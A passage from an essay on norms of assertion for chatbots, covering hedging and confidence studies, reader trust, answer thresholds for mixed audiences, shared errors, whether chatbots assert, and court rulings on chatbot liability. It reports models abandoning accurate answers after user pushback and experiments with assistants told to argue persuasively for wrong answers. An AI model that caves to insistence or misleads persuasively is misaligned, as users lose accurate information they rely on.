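When J is 1, "one of the four" is the best guess, which amounts to declining to guess. As J rises, the best guess names fewer schools. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is never best, because "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" rules out just as much and is more likely to be true.

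Whether a guess is good also depends on the question. "Yale" was a good answer to "Where will he go?", but if somebody asks "Will he go to Yale?", the better guess is "no", which is 62% likely.

*Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien, 2025) describes a test of this theory. Quillien and two colleagues showed people a box of coloured balls and asked them to guess the colour of a ball drawn at random, naming as many colours as they liked. When nine of the twelve balls were the same colour, most people named only that colour, and when all four colours were equally common, almost everyone named all four. The trade-off theory predicted the results well overall, but it did worse on a box with five balls of one colour, three each of two others and one of the last. It predicted that most people would name two colours, but they mostly named one or three. Naming two means choosing arbitrarily between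 the tied colours. Dorst and Mandelkern's version of Filtering allows this because "heads" seems a fine guess about a fair coin.

Their formula does not penalize a wrong guess, whereas a test with penalties takes points off for a wrong answer. Leaving out the penalty is reasonable when the listener knows she is hearing a guess. If a chatbot chooses "Yale" this way and prints it without a hedge, the reader may rely on an answer that has a 62% chance of being wrong. The theory also suggests that a model unsure of the painter's birthday can give a less specific answer, such as "in the spring of 1931", instead of adding "probably" to an exact date. The less specific answer may satisfy the knowledge norm.

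### Do models' hedges match their confidence?

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently enough that a reader could learn what it meant. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by this lenient standard on 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by having it answer the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. For each model and question set, they then averaged these measurements over every sentence containing "perhaps" to find the confidence that the word indicated.

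Within one set of questions, these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with a typical error of 8 to 16 percentage points. When Liu and Cohan applied averages from one set to another, the error grew to between 12 and 29 points. Different hedges also accompanied similar levels of confidence. For most models, the ranking of hedges by confidence was fairly stable across tasks, partly because the researchers had counted "no hedge" as one of the markers. Without it, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for one Qwen model and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For models like these, a reader can infer something about confidence from the presence of a hedge, but little from its wording.

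Wording that matches a model's confidence can still mislead if the confidence is misplaced. A model that wrongly answers 14 March every time is fully confident by this measure, so matching wording would state the wrong date without a hedge. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared confidence with how often the answers were right, using 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the models' internal probabilities matched their accuracy best, followed by agreement between repeated answers, then hedges such as "probably". Stated percentages such as "73% confident" matched it worst, although they look more exact than hedges.

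When some of the models had to write their own answers, neither their hedges nor their internal probabilities matched their accuracy well. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 49 percentage points for hedges and 54 for internal probabilities. All of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and confidence matched accuracy better as size increased.

To turn hedges into numbers, the researchers asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that each phrase suggested. The ranges averaged 22 to 29 points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the least confident phrases than most other groups did, while Japanese speakers read less into the most confident ones. So a model that chose its hedges perfectly for one group of readers could still mislead another.

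### How readers respond

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested whether markers of confidence and sources affect people's trust in a chatbot. Each of 5,151 American adults who used AI saw one screenshot of a question and a reply. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the reply was either right or wrong. The wrong drug reply gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams instead of 100. There were six versions of the display:

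- no marker
- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing sources
- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree" or a warning that few sources said the same

Before participants learned whether the reply was right, those who saw the plain confidence label trusted the chatbot most, followed by those who saw source icons and then those who saw percentages. The differences were small, and the markers often did no better than no marker.

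The level of confidence had a clearer effect. Among people who saw a confidence marker, the average accuracy rating was 3.77 out of 5 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Right replies were rated almost exactly the same as high-confidence ones, and wrong replies almost exactly the same as low-confidence ones. People were so poor at spotting errors that the markers, which were unrelated to correctness, affected their ratings about as much as correctness did.

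Once participants learned whether the reply was right, the type of marker no longer detectably affected their trust. Trust fell by 1.4 points on the five-point scale after a wrong reply and rose by about half a point after a right one. Warren and colleagues also found that errors marked with high confidence caused slightly steeper drops in trust, which fits the idea that a speaker who hedges takes on less responsibility.

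Participants saw only one reply, so they had no chance to learn whether the "high confidence" marker was reliable. The experiment shows that a marker can sway people who have no reason to believe it, but not how much an accurate marker would help someone who uses the same chatbot every day.

In separate interviews with eight AI users, some took a percentage to be the chance that the reply was correct. Others took it to be the share of the reply that was correct, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A person who reads "85% confident" that way will check less because of a marker meant to express doubt.

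Naming a source avoids this ambiguity, but a speaker who named the source of every claim would be tiresome. *Contextual expectations and norms of evidential disclosure in assertion* (2026) reports an experiment in which listeners expected speakers to use a phrase such as "reportedly" when the evidence was less direct than the context suggested, but not when it was more direct. A clerk at a departure gate who has only heard the gate number from a colleague should say so, because passengers assume that she can see it on her screen. If people expect the same of chatbots, what a chatbot should disclose depends on what its users assume. A chatbot whose users think it has live departure data should say "This flight usually leaves from gate 42" if it only has information about the usual gate.

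### Objections to hedging

If a system hedges every answer, its hedges don't help users decide what to check. Suppose a model gives 900 answers, 600 from a group that is 98% reliable and 300 from a group that is 70% reliable. It makes 12 mistakes in the first group and 90 in the second. If it writes "probably" in all 900, a user who checks every hedged answer has to check 900 to find 102 mistakes. If it hedges only the 300 less reliable answers, she can find 90 of the mistakes by checking 300.

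The positional norm allows a speaker to hedge everything she says. Anyone who knows something also thinks it, so a speaker who knows the gate is 42 can say "I think it's 42" without breaking the norm. Van Elswyk notes that this can still mislead, because listeners will infer that she doesn't know. A norm for chatbots should therefore also require an unhedged answer, or at least a hedge that expresses more confidence, when the evidence supports one.

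Another objection is that readers drop hedges when they repeat claims. A student reads that the painter "was probably born in Bergen" and writes in an essay that she was born there. On van Elswyk's account, the chatbot is responsible only for what it presented as probable. If a teacher asks the student how he knows, he can't defer to the chatbot and has to defend the stronger claim himself. That settles whom to blame, but the essay's readers still get an unqualified claim. It may help to include the reason for doubt in the answer, as in "One amateur website gives Bergen, and I found no other source." The student can leave that out too, but it at least gives him something to check first.

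Hedging can also be a way to avoid blame. The linguist Elin McCready has proposed that the purpose of hedges is to protect the speaker's reputation. Van Elswyk objects that listeners would then gain nothing from hedges and have no reason to pay attention to them. He also points out that English has other phrases for this purpose. "Don't hold me to this, but it's gate 42" limits the speaker's responsibility without indicating how good her evidence is. A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is closer to that phrase than to "probably".

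Van Elswyk accepts that people sometimes hedge for selfish reasons, and that they are hard to catch because anyone can claim to have had doubts. Their listeners end up with a weaker belief than a franker answer would have justified. A chatbot's developer can't use this excuse as easily, because anyone with an answer key can check how often the model's hedged answers are right. If 97% of the answers it marks "possibly" are right, the check would show that the hedge protects the developer and leaves users less confident than they should be.

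### When a hedge is the best choice

A hedged answer is better than "I don't know" only if the suggestion is good enough to act on, and better than an unhedged answer only if the warning would change what the asker does. Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot for her gate, and its best guess is 42. If it says "It's 42", she walks straight there and loses 40 minutes if the answer is wrong. If it says "I don't know", she spends 10 minutes finding a departures screen. If it says "I think it's 42, but check the screen on the way", she spends 2 minutes checking and loses another 15 if she has to turn back.

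If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, she loses an average of 12 minutes after the flat answer, 10 after "I don't know" and 6.5 after the hedge. With only the first two options, the chatbot should answer when its chance of being right is above 75%. If it can also hedge, the hedge is the best reply when that chance is between about 47% and 92%.

The range depends on how quickly she can check, and on whether she does. If there were no screen on the way and she had to find one before setting off, she would lose 10 minutes whether the chatbot hedged or said it didn't know. A hedged answer likewise saves no time for a nurse who has to look up every dose before giving it, and if she is in a hurry she may give the dose without checking.

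## Speakers consulted by millions of unknown people

A pharmacist who takes a call from that nurse can hear that she is in a hurry and ask what the drug is for. A chatbot may receive the same question, word for word, from a nurse, a novelist and a student revising for an exam. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and a model often has little information about a user beyond what they type. This is awkward for philosophers who think the standard for an assertion depends partly on who is listening.

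### How the audience could change the standard

In DeRose's best-known example, a man wants to deposit his pay on Saturday instead of joining a long queue at the bank on Friday afternoon. He was at the bank on a Saturday two weeks ago, so when his wife wonders whether it will be open, he says he knows it will. In a second version, an important cheque will bounce unless the money is in the account by Monday, and she reminds him that banks change their hours. This time, although he has the same evidence, he admits that he doesn't know and goes in to make sure.

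DeRose concludes that "know" expresses a higher standard in the second conversation. He keeps the knowledge norm, so the standard for saying "It'll be open" rises too. He also uses the norm to argue for his view of "know". Because assertion requires knowledge, and what people may properly assert varies with the conversation, he argues that the standard for "know" must vary too. *How to Link Assertion and Knowledge Without Going Contextualist* replies that this argument equivocates on what makes an assertion "warranted". Someone who thinks "know" has one fixed standard can say, following Williamson, that practical considerations affect how far speakers adhere to the norm.

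Turri can also keep the standard for "know" fixed in *Epistemic Invariantism and Speech Act Contextualism*, because he distinguishes asserting from guaranteeing. "It'll be open" could be an assertion in the first conversation and closer to a guarantee in the second.

Hawthorne and Stanley have defended a more surprising view, called pragmatic encroachment, that practical stakes affect whether a person knows something. On this view, the man can know that the bank will be open in the first version and fail to know it in the second, just because he has more to lose.

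According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldberg's norm of assertion varies with the conversation. It often requires knowledge, perhaps by default, but some conversations require only reasonable belief and others may require certainty. The standard depends partly on what all the parties could reasonably take to be common ground, such as what information they need and how good the available information is likely to be.

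All these views are hard to apply when the speaker can't tell who is asking. If DeRose or Turri is right, the nurse and the novelist may call for different standards or different speech acts, even though they type identical questions. Pragmatic encroachment faces a further difficulty because a chatbot has no stakes of its own. If only the speaker's stakes count, the model could know a dose by a low standard even when the nurse's patient might die. A defender could add that the asker's stakes count too, but the model would then need to find out what they are.

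On Goldberg's view, if the nurse doesn't mention her patient, her need isn't common ground and doesn't raise the standard. That may be fair to the model, since a speaker can hardly be blamed for missing a need nobody mentioned. But the developer knows that some nurses will ask, even if the model can't identify them. Goldberg (2013) notes in *Anonymous Assertions* that a speaker with an unknown audience can still know that any competent listener understands that assertions must meet some standard. This gives the speaker a reason to meet a general standard, but no information about what a particular listener needs.

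Advice requires even more information about the asker. *In Conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2023) points out that "It's raining" is true or false depending on the weather, whereas "Seek out therapy immediately" also has to suit the listener's wants or needs.

### One threshold for a mixed audience

Suppose everyone who asks a certain question gains 1 point from a correct answer and 0 from "I don't know". If the answer is wrong, 99% of them lose 1 point and the other 1%, the high-stakes askers, lose 1,000 points. By the earlier threshold formula, the system should answer ordinary askers when its confidence is above 50%, and high-stakes askers when it is above 99.9%. If it can't tell the two groups apart, the average loss from a wrong answer is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99 points, which gives a single threshold of 10.99/11.99, or about 92%.

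If the system is 80% confident, an answer would gain each ordinary asker 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average and lose each high-stakes asker 199.2. For every 100 askers, 99 would gain a total of 59.4 points and one would lose 199.2. Under the single rule, the system therefore withholds the answer from everyone, including the 99 who would benefit. At 95% confidence, it makes the opposite mistake and answers everyone, including the high-stakes askers, who lose about 49 points each on average.

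The threshold depends heavily on how many askers have a lot to lose:

| Share of high-stakes askers | Average cost of a wrong answer | Single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.1 | 52% |
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 1% | 11.0 | 92% |
| 20% | 200.8 | 99.5% |

When an AI system is 80% confident in its answer, answering everyone is worthwhile only if fewer than about 3 in 1,000 askers have a lot at stake. A developer would struggle to estimate such a small share from anonymous questions.

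Using the single threshold also means assuming that small gains for many people can outweigh a large loss for one. Someone who rejects that trade-off might insist on 99.9% for everybody, which would leave ordinary askers with very few answers.

### Finding out what an answer is for

One remedy is for the system to ask whether the user is about to give the drug to somebody. If everyone replied truthfully, it could answer the 99 ordinary askers and send the other one to a pharmacist. Suppose we subtract 0.05 points per person for the time and patience the extra question takes. That still leaves 59.4 − 5 = 54.4 points for every 100 askers. But some high-stakes askers may say no just to get an answer, or because they don't want to reveal a medical problem. If more than about 27% of them do so, asking is worse than giving no answer.

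A system that adapts to what people say about themselves may also adapt when it shouldn't. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) describes research in which every model tested abandoned accurate answers after users pushed back. A system can have good reason to change its threshold for answering when a user explains her purpose, but it should not change the answer just because she insists.

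A developer could instead vary the standard by topic. This would not help in the example, where everyone asks the same question, but it could separate quiz questions, which might belong in the table's first row, from questions about drug doses, which might belong in the last. Google seems to have done something similar with elections. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* reports that before the 2024 UK general election, Google's Gemini often declined to answer questions about it, while ChatGPT-4o generally answered. Such caution is still reasonable, since Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports factual errors in nearly 36% of four leading chatbots' answers to election questions.

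Developers haven't always been so cautious about health. *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* describes a test from early 2025 in which five chatbots refused to answer only two of 250 health questions, although experts rated half of the answers problematic. A question's topic is also only a rough guide to how much depends on the answer. Someone asking about a drug dose may be a novelist who needs it for a scene, and someone asking when a shop closes may have to collect medicine there before a long weekend.

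The third remedy is to answer and add a warning for the people who need it: "It's probably 100 milligrams, but don't give that to anyone without checking." The system doesn't have to identify the high-stakes askers, because they can usually tell that the warning applies to them. The ordinary askers keep their 59.4 points, and the system does better than it would by staying silent as long as fewer than about 30% of the high-stakes askers ignore the warning. The true share may be higher. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, though people with a lot to lose may check more often.

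Sometimes whether an answer is true depends on a fact about the asker that the system doesn't know. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found that ChatGPT had said travel insurance was mandatory for visits to countries in Europe's Schengen area. The law requires it only for people who travel on a visa, and UK residents don't need one. Here the system can avoid the problem without asking anything by saying "You need it if you're travelling on a visa", which is true for every reader.

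### Scattered errors and shared errors

Suppose 10 million people ask a question that the system answers correctly 98% of the time. If it writes a new answer for each person and its mistakes are independent, about 200,000 people will get a wrong answer, give or take a few hundred. If it gives everyone the same answer, there is a 98% chance that it misleads nobody and a 2% chance that it misleads all 10 million. The expected number of wrong answers is 200,000 either way, so a scoring rule that adds up points treats the two systems alike.

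For a quiz question, that seems right. But if the question is which day to vote, 200,000 mistaken voters scattered across a country might not change the result, while 10 million could ruin the election. Shared errors are worse when the harm grows faster than the number of people misled.

People can also protect themselves from scattered errors by asking again. If everyone asked three times and accepted only an answer that came up at least twice, independent errors would mislead at most about 12,000 people. Asking again doesn't help against a shared error, but a single correction can fix it for everyone who asks later.

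Real errors are somewhere in between. The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks (*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, 2026). Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But some presented outdated information as current, several gave a rule from one part of the UK as though it applied everywhere, and there were a few clear inconsistencies. An outdated figure is likely to be a shared error, because different conversations draw on the same old source. An answer that is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday is harder to classify, because a single daily test can't show whether everyone who asked on Sunday was misled or only some of them.

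Different companies' models can share errors too. In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims circulating online, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model all accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real. When given a link to a fake picture of a political rally in Wigan, Grok described it as real, ChatGPT as a car boot sale, and a Gemini model as the back of a bus. Comparing the models' answers would have alerted a user to a problem with the rally picture, but would have made her more confident that the window picture was real.

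All the models that had been wrong about the window gave the right answer after Full Fact published its article. Google objected that the trial used out-of-date models through a channel for developers, and OpenAI said that the trial did not test the usual ChatGPT experience. These are good reasons not to treat the 39 errors as a measure of what most users see, but they matter less to the point that agreement between models can be misleading.

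### Can users learn whom to trust?

If people quickly learned how reliable a chatbot was, its developer could worry less about their different needs, because each person could decide how much to rely on it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn this. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant. For the first four conversations, the researchers told some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. In the fifth, every assistant disagreed with the participant.

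The table shows how often participants switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation. In the first two experiments, participants had felt unsure about the question, and the assistant was right about half the time. In the third, they had felt sure and had answered correctly, so the assistant was always wrong.

| Experiment | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
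|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the right answers came to rely less on a bad assistant, though even then it often persuaded those who were unsure. Without that feedback, its record made no detectable difference, as the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, participants rated the bad assistant as wrong more often than the good one but followed it just as readily. All of them had read a warning that the assistant might sometimes be wrong.

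In a fourth experiment, AI advisers persuaded people in 83% of conversations and human advisers in 65%. The human advisers were other participants, so this doesn't show that people prefer a chatbot to an expert. The researchers had told the AI advisers to be as persuasive as possible, unlike a chatbot that simply gets a date wrong. In the third experiment, people changed their minds only 17% of the time after a bare statement of the answer, compared with 42% after a conversation. A wrong answer may therefore do less harm when it is stated flatly than when it comes with a fluent explanation.

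Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes the second International AI Safety Report, which gives two reasons why people follow bad advice from automated systems. They miss signs of error, or they think the system's judgement is better than their own. Users who ask about things they don't know and never learn whether the answer was right have little chance of correcting either mistake.

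### Experts, reference works and broadcasters

Other speakers also have large or unfamiliar audiences, and each has some way of limiting the harm from mistakes. A doctor sees one patient at a time and can ask about allergies before recommending a drug. An encyclopaedia's editors don't know their readers, but every reader sees the same entry, so the editors can check it once for everyone, and anyone who finds a mistake can point to the page. A broadcaster speaks to millions of strangers, but rivals and specialists are listening too, and it can correct itself on the same programme.

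A chatbot's audience is as large and varied as a broadcaster's, but it answers each person privately. McNeil (2026) observes in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?* that nobody else sees the answer in a personal conversation with an AI, so nobody challenges it. Goldberg's work on anonymity suggests why this matters. He argues that when speakers hide their identity, nobody can hold them to their responsibilities, so listeners are entitled to expect less of them. A chatbot isn't anonymous in his sense, since users know which company runs it. But he concludes more broadly that assertions are suited to passing on knowledge partly because they are public, and a private answer lacks some of that protection.

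A developer can borrow from all three. A chatbot can ask questions, as a doctor does, and its developer can check the answers to common questions in advance, as an encyclopaedia's editors do. If 10 million people will ask a question and the answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, checking it protects 200,000 people from a wrong answer on average, which would justify days of work. The same effort spent on the landscape painter's birthday might protect nobody. The duty to check should therefore depend on how many people ask a question, not just on how many use the system.

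Publishing corrections, as a broadcaster does, would let outsiders see which answers had been wrong. A developer that keeps records of conversations could also contact the people who received a dangerous answer, which a broadcaster can't do. But this would reduce users' privacy, because the developer would have to keep and search their questions about their health.

### The harm of silence

Wide use is sometimes a reason to speak, because needless silence from a chatbot that millions of people rely on can harm millions. With 10 million askers and 80% confidence in the earlier example, silence loses the ordinary askers 5.94 million points but spares the high-stakes askers a loss of 19.92 million. A larger audience multiplies both figures equally, so it doesn't change the threshold.

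The argument is much stronger if people who get no answer turn to a worse source. In the calculation, someone who hears "I don't know" neither gains nor loses. Suppose everyone who hears it turns to a website that is right 70% of the time and acts on what it says. The high-stakes askers would then lose an average of 299.3 points each, compared with 199.2 if they had acted on the chatbot's answer. Giving an answer with an 80% chance of being right would then be better than abstaining for everybody, whatever their stakes.

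Some evidence suggests that the alternatives to asking a chatbot can be worse. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test that the American broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. A chatbot that refused to discuss such stories might send people to a search engine that repeats them.

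This doesn't carry over to drug doses, where a pharmacist is a far better source than most chatbots. A nurse on a ward can phone a pharmacist, but a parent with a sick child at midnight may have nobody to ask, and the chatbot may be unable to tell which of them typed the question.

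## Whether the norm binds the model or its developer

If the parent is told the wrong dose, it isn't obvious who has broken a norm. The model produced the sentence, one company trained the model, and another may run the website the parent used. Philosophers disagree about which of them, if any, made an assertion.

A simpler case helps to compare their views. A customer asks an online shop's support chatbot how long she has to return some headphones. The shop allows 30 days, but the chatbot replies, "You have 60 days." She sends the headphones back on day 45, and the shop refuses to refund her. Nobody at the shop wrote the reply or saw it before she did.

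### Did the chatbot assert anything?

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) gives three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, chatbots, like assertions, arguably serve in part to give people information. Second, chatbots seem to switch between asserting, asking and pretending, and people who complain about a false statement in an answer don't complain about one in a short story. Third, a chatbot can do much of what we expect of somebody who has made a claim. If a customer asks "Are you sure?", it can give a reason or retract the claim.

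Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, accept that some training may give a model's outputs the function of describing the world. But they think assertion is a social practice with norms, so only something that others can sanction can make assertions. Williams and Bayne explain that this involves three conditions: listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Chatbots may meet the first two, because people notice which ones are reliable and developers train them on human ratings. Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots fail the third, which would probably require them to be conscious or to care about something.

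They compare a chatbot to a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself, but nobody would say the reports had punished it. In the refund case, the customer can give the chatbot one star, and the developer may use her rating to retrain it. On this view, she has helped repair a device, and the shop is the only party with a reputation to lose.

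It is less clear that a speaker has to mind losing credibility. Someone on her deathbed who no longer cares what anybody thinks of her can still make assertions and lie. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that she has other interests, while a chatbot has none. But then the argument depends on whether chatbots have interests at all, which the customer can't tell from the reply about her headphones.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same conclusion from the ethics of conversation. A cooperative speaker considers the listener's goal when deciding what to say, which Almotahari calls discursive respect. This respect benefits the listener and limits what the speaker may do, so a listener who doesn't return it is "mooching". If models had this respect for us, we would owe them respect in return. He argues that we don't owe them this, so they lack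 discursive respect and can't be cooperative speakers. He also argues that assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do in the best cases, which requires the ability to cooperate, so models can't assert.

A shop assistant who looked up the refund rule would have a complaint if the customer walked off while he was answering, whereas the chatbot has none if she closes the window. This supports Almotahari's claim about what we owe chatbots, but the link to assertion is weaker, because a bored assistant who despises his customers can still tell them the refund rule. Almotahari can reply that this assistant has the *ability* to cooperate, even if he isn't using it. Almotahari also admits that his use of "assertion" is partly a decision about terminology, and that the word could cover a wider range of statements. The customer could therefore accept his whole argument and still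 want to know who is answerable for the 60-day figure.

### Fiction and half-assertion

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes further and argues that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless. On most theories, words get their meaning from speakers' intentions, from conventions that speakers follow, or from the right causal links to the world, and he thinks current chatbots lack what these theories require. People still learn things from chatbots, and he explains this by arguing that users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks. People can learn about the real world from such games. For example, if somebody says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, the listener imagines Italy as a boot and learns where Crotone is.

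In the refund case, the customer can imagine a helpful assistant without being deluded about what she is talking to. She still comes away with a belief about the shop's actual rule, so the shop can't defend itself by saying that the 60 days were part of a fiction. Mallory compares chatbots with scientific instruments, and when an instrument is faulty, we usually ask who made it and who vouched for it.

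Williams and Bayne think the evidence doesn't support a plain yes or no on whether chatbots can assert. Drawing on how children develop the ability to assert, they propose a category of proto-assertion for borderline speakers, which would include chatbots. This fits the support chatbot, which can explain and withdraw its claim but can't pay the refund. It also suggests that norms could partly apply to a chatbot, as they do to a small child, whom we correct for making things up but don't hold to her word. Adults remain responsible for the child, so the customer of a proto-asserting chatbot would still need to find somebody else to hold responsible.

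### Speaking for a company

Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that people or companies make assertions through machines. As Williams and Bayne retell his example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour. She speaks, but he makes the request and is responsible for it. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, attributes a similar view to Mitchell Green and Jan Michel. Butlin and Viebahn also allow that people can use AI systems to make assertions by proxy, but deny that the systems themselves assert anything.

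Ordinary speech supports this view of the refund case. When the customer rings the shop to complain, she will probably say "You told me I had 60 days", and by "you" she will mean the shop. She is unlikely to blame the model's developer, who doesn't know the shop's refund rule. So the party that asserts by proxy may be the business that put the model on its website rather than the developer.

Williams and Bayne object that proxy assertion normally has an obvious principal, the person for whom the proxy speaks, as when the daughter speaks for her father. The principal is harder to identify for a general-purpose chatbot. If a user asks one for the landscape painter's birthday, the developer is the most likely principal, but it never set out to tell anyone about her. If a user asks it to draft a letter and then signs the letter, the user is the principal.

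Another difficulty is that the father decided what his daughter would ask for. If she forgets and asks for sugar instead, he hasn't asked for sugar, though he may still have to pay if the shopkeeper has opened the bag. Likewise, the shop may have to honour the chatbot's 60 days without having asserted them. The proxy view therefore explains a chatbot's correct statements of the refund rule better than its mistakes, which are what people dispute.

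Löhr thinks that proxy views overlook the commitments speakers make to their listeners. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, you are responsible to her in particular for its being true and for having a good reason to say it. When a chatbot gives the wrong time for a film, the user complains to the chatbot, and it apologises. Löhr argues that the only vocabulary we have for these exchanges is the one we use for conversations between people, which assigns commitments to the speaker. But the chatbot doesn't seem able to bear responsibility, and nobody else seems to be the right target. He calls this a speech act responsibility gap. Either chatbots don't really speak, or we should broaden our idea of responsibility to include them, and he prefers the second option.

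The customer's dealings with the shop involve two kinds of accountability. During the chat, she can reasonably challenge the chatbot, because only it can explain or correct the claim on the spot. Once she has lost the money, an apology from the chatbot is worth nothing to her. Löhr's argument is persuasive about the first kind of accountability. The gap in the second kind is small when a business speaks to its own customers, and much larger when a general-purpose chatbot gives a stranger a wrong date.

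### Does a company know a sentence it has never seen?

If the shop asserted that she had 60 days, it broke both the knowledge norm and the truth norm, because the claim was false. It would also struggle to defend itself under the reasonable-belief norm, since its own written policy was evidence against the claim.

True answers raise a different problem, because the developer may not know the facts they state. If the shop's chatbot had replied "You have 30 days", nobody at the shop would have seen that sentence either, but the shop would have known the fact it stated, because its managers set the rule. But when a general-purpose chatbot correctly gives the painter's birthday, perhaps nobody at the developer has heard of her.

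An airline's chief executive doesn't know which gate a flight leaves from, but the airline can be said to know because a clerk does. By analogy, a developer might know the birthday through its model, if the model reliably has the correct answer. However, the clerk herself knows the gate, and she can notice that the departures screen has frozen and tell somebody. Many people who favour the proxy view do so because they doubt that models know anything, so they can't use the model's knowledge to explain how the company knows.

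A developer could instead treat the model as an instrument. A laboratory can know last night's temperature from a recording thermometer, but only after somebody reads the record, and nobody at the developer reads most of the chatbot's answers. The developer may not satisfy Willard-Kyle's norm either. That norm requires only being in a position to know, but being able to look up an answer isn't enough to put someone in that position.

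Publishers of reference works also put out thousands of sentences that their directors have never read. But an editor normally reads each entry before anyone buys the book, whereas the customer was the first person to read the chatbot's reply. If a publisher printed its contributors' entries unread, we would probably ask why it had no editor, rather than whether it knew that a particular entry was true.

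### How courts have assigned responsibility

Courts have mostly taken the second approach, asking who controlled a system and what care they took. The best-known case closely resembles the headphones example. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying his ticket. According to the airline's website, which the reply linked to, passengers couldn't claim after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

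In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument on 14 February 2024. It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, because Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It also held that Moffatt didn't have to check one part of the website against another. He received about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The German lawyer Bahr quotes a passage in which the tribunal also considered Moffatt's behavior, noting that he had looked into bereavement fares and pursued a partial refund, as the chatbot had advised.

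A German court went further on 12 May 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued a cosmetic medicine company whose two directors are doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. When asked whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the company's chatbot answered yes. When asked again in different words, it gave them two more specialist titles that don't exist. Neither doctor held a specialist qualification, and the company said it had trained the chatbot only on its own web pages and similar material, which contained no such claim.

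The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers involved no human decision. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the answers were the company's own conduct because it had chosen to use the chatbot and had enough control over it. The judges compared an earlier case about software that assembled contracts without human help, though they acknowledged that people had written the text it used. They also rejected the argument that customers know AI makes mistakes. They thought many people trust a machine's answer more than a person's.

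DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that the ruling is consistent with the Canadian one because it rejects the defence that a chatbot is a third party. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and in June CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling as not final.

Search engines are a harder case because they have traditionally pointed users to other people's statements. The regional court in Munich considered Google's AI summaries in LG München I (2026), a judgment dated 28 May. A search for a publisher's name together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested, had produced a summary that began with "Yes", accused the publisher of dubious practices and linked it to companies it had no connection with. None of the web pages cited in the summary made that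 link.

The court held that the summary was Google's own statement. The summary had its own wording and structure and contained claims found in none of the sources, and only Google could influence the algorithms behind it. The judges also pointed out that the publisher couldn't sue the cited websites, which had never made the accusations, so treating the summary like a list of links could leave the publisher without a remedy. This is a legal version of Löhr's gap, which the court filled by attributing the statement to Google.

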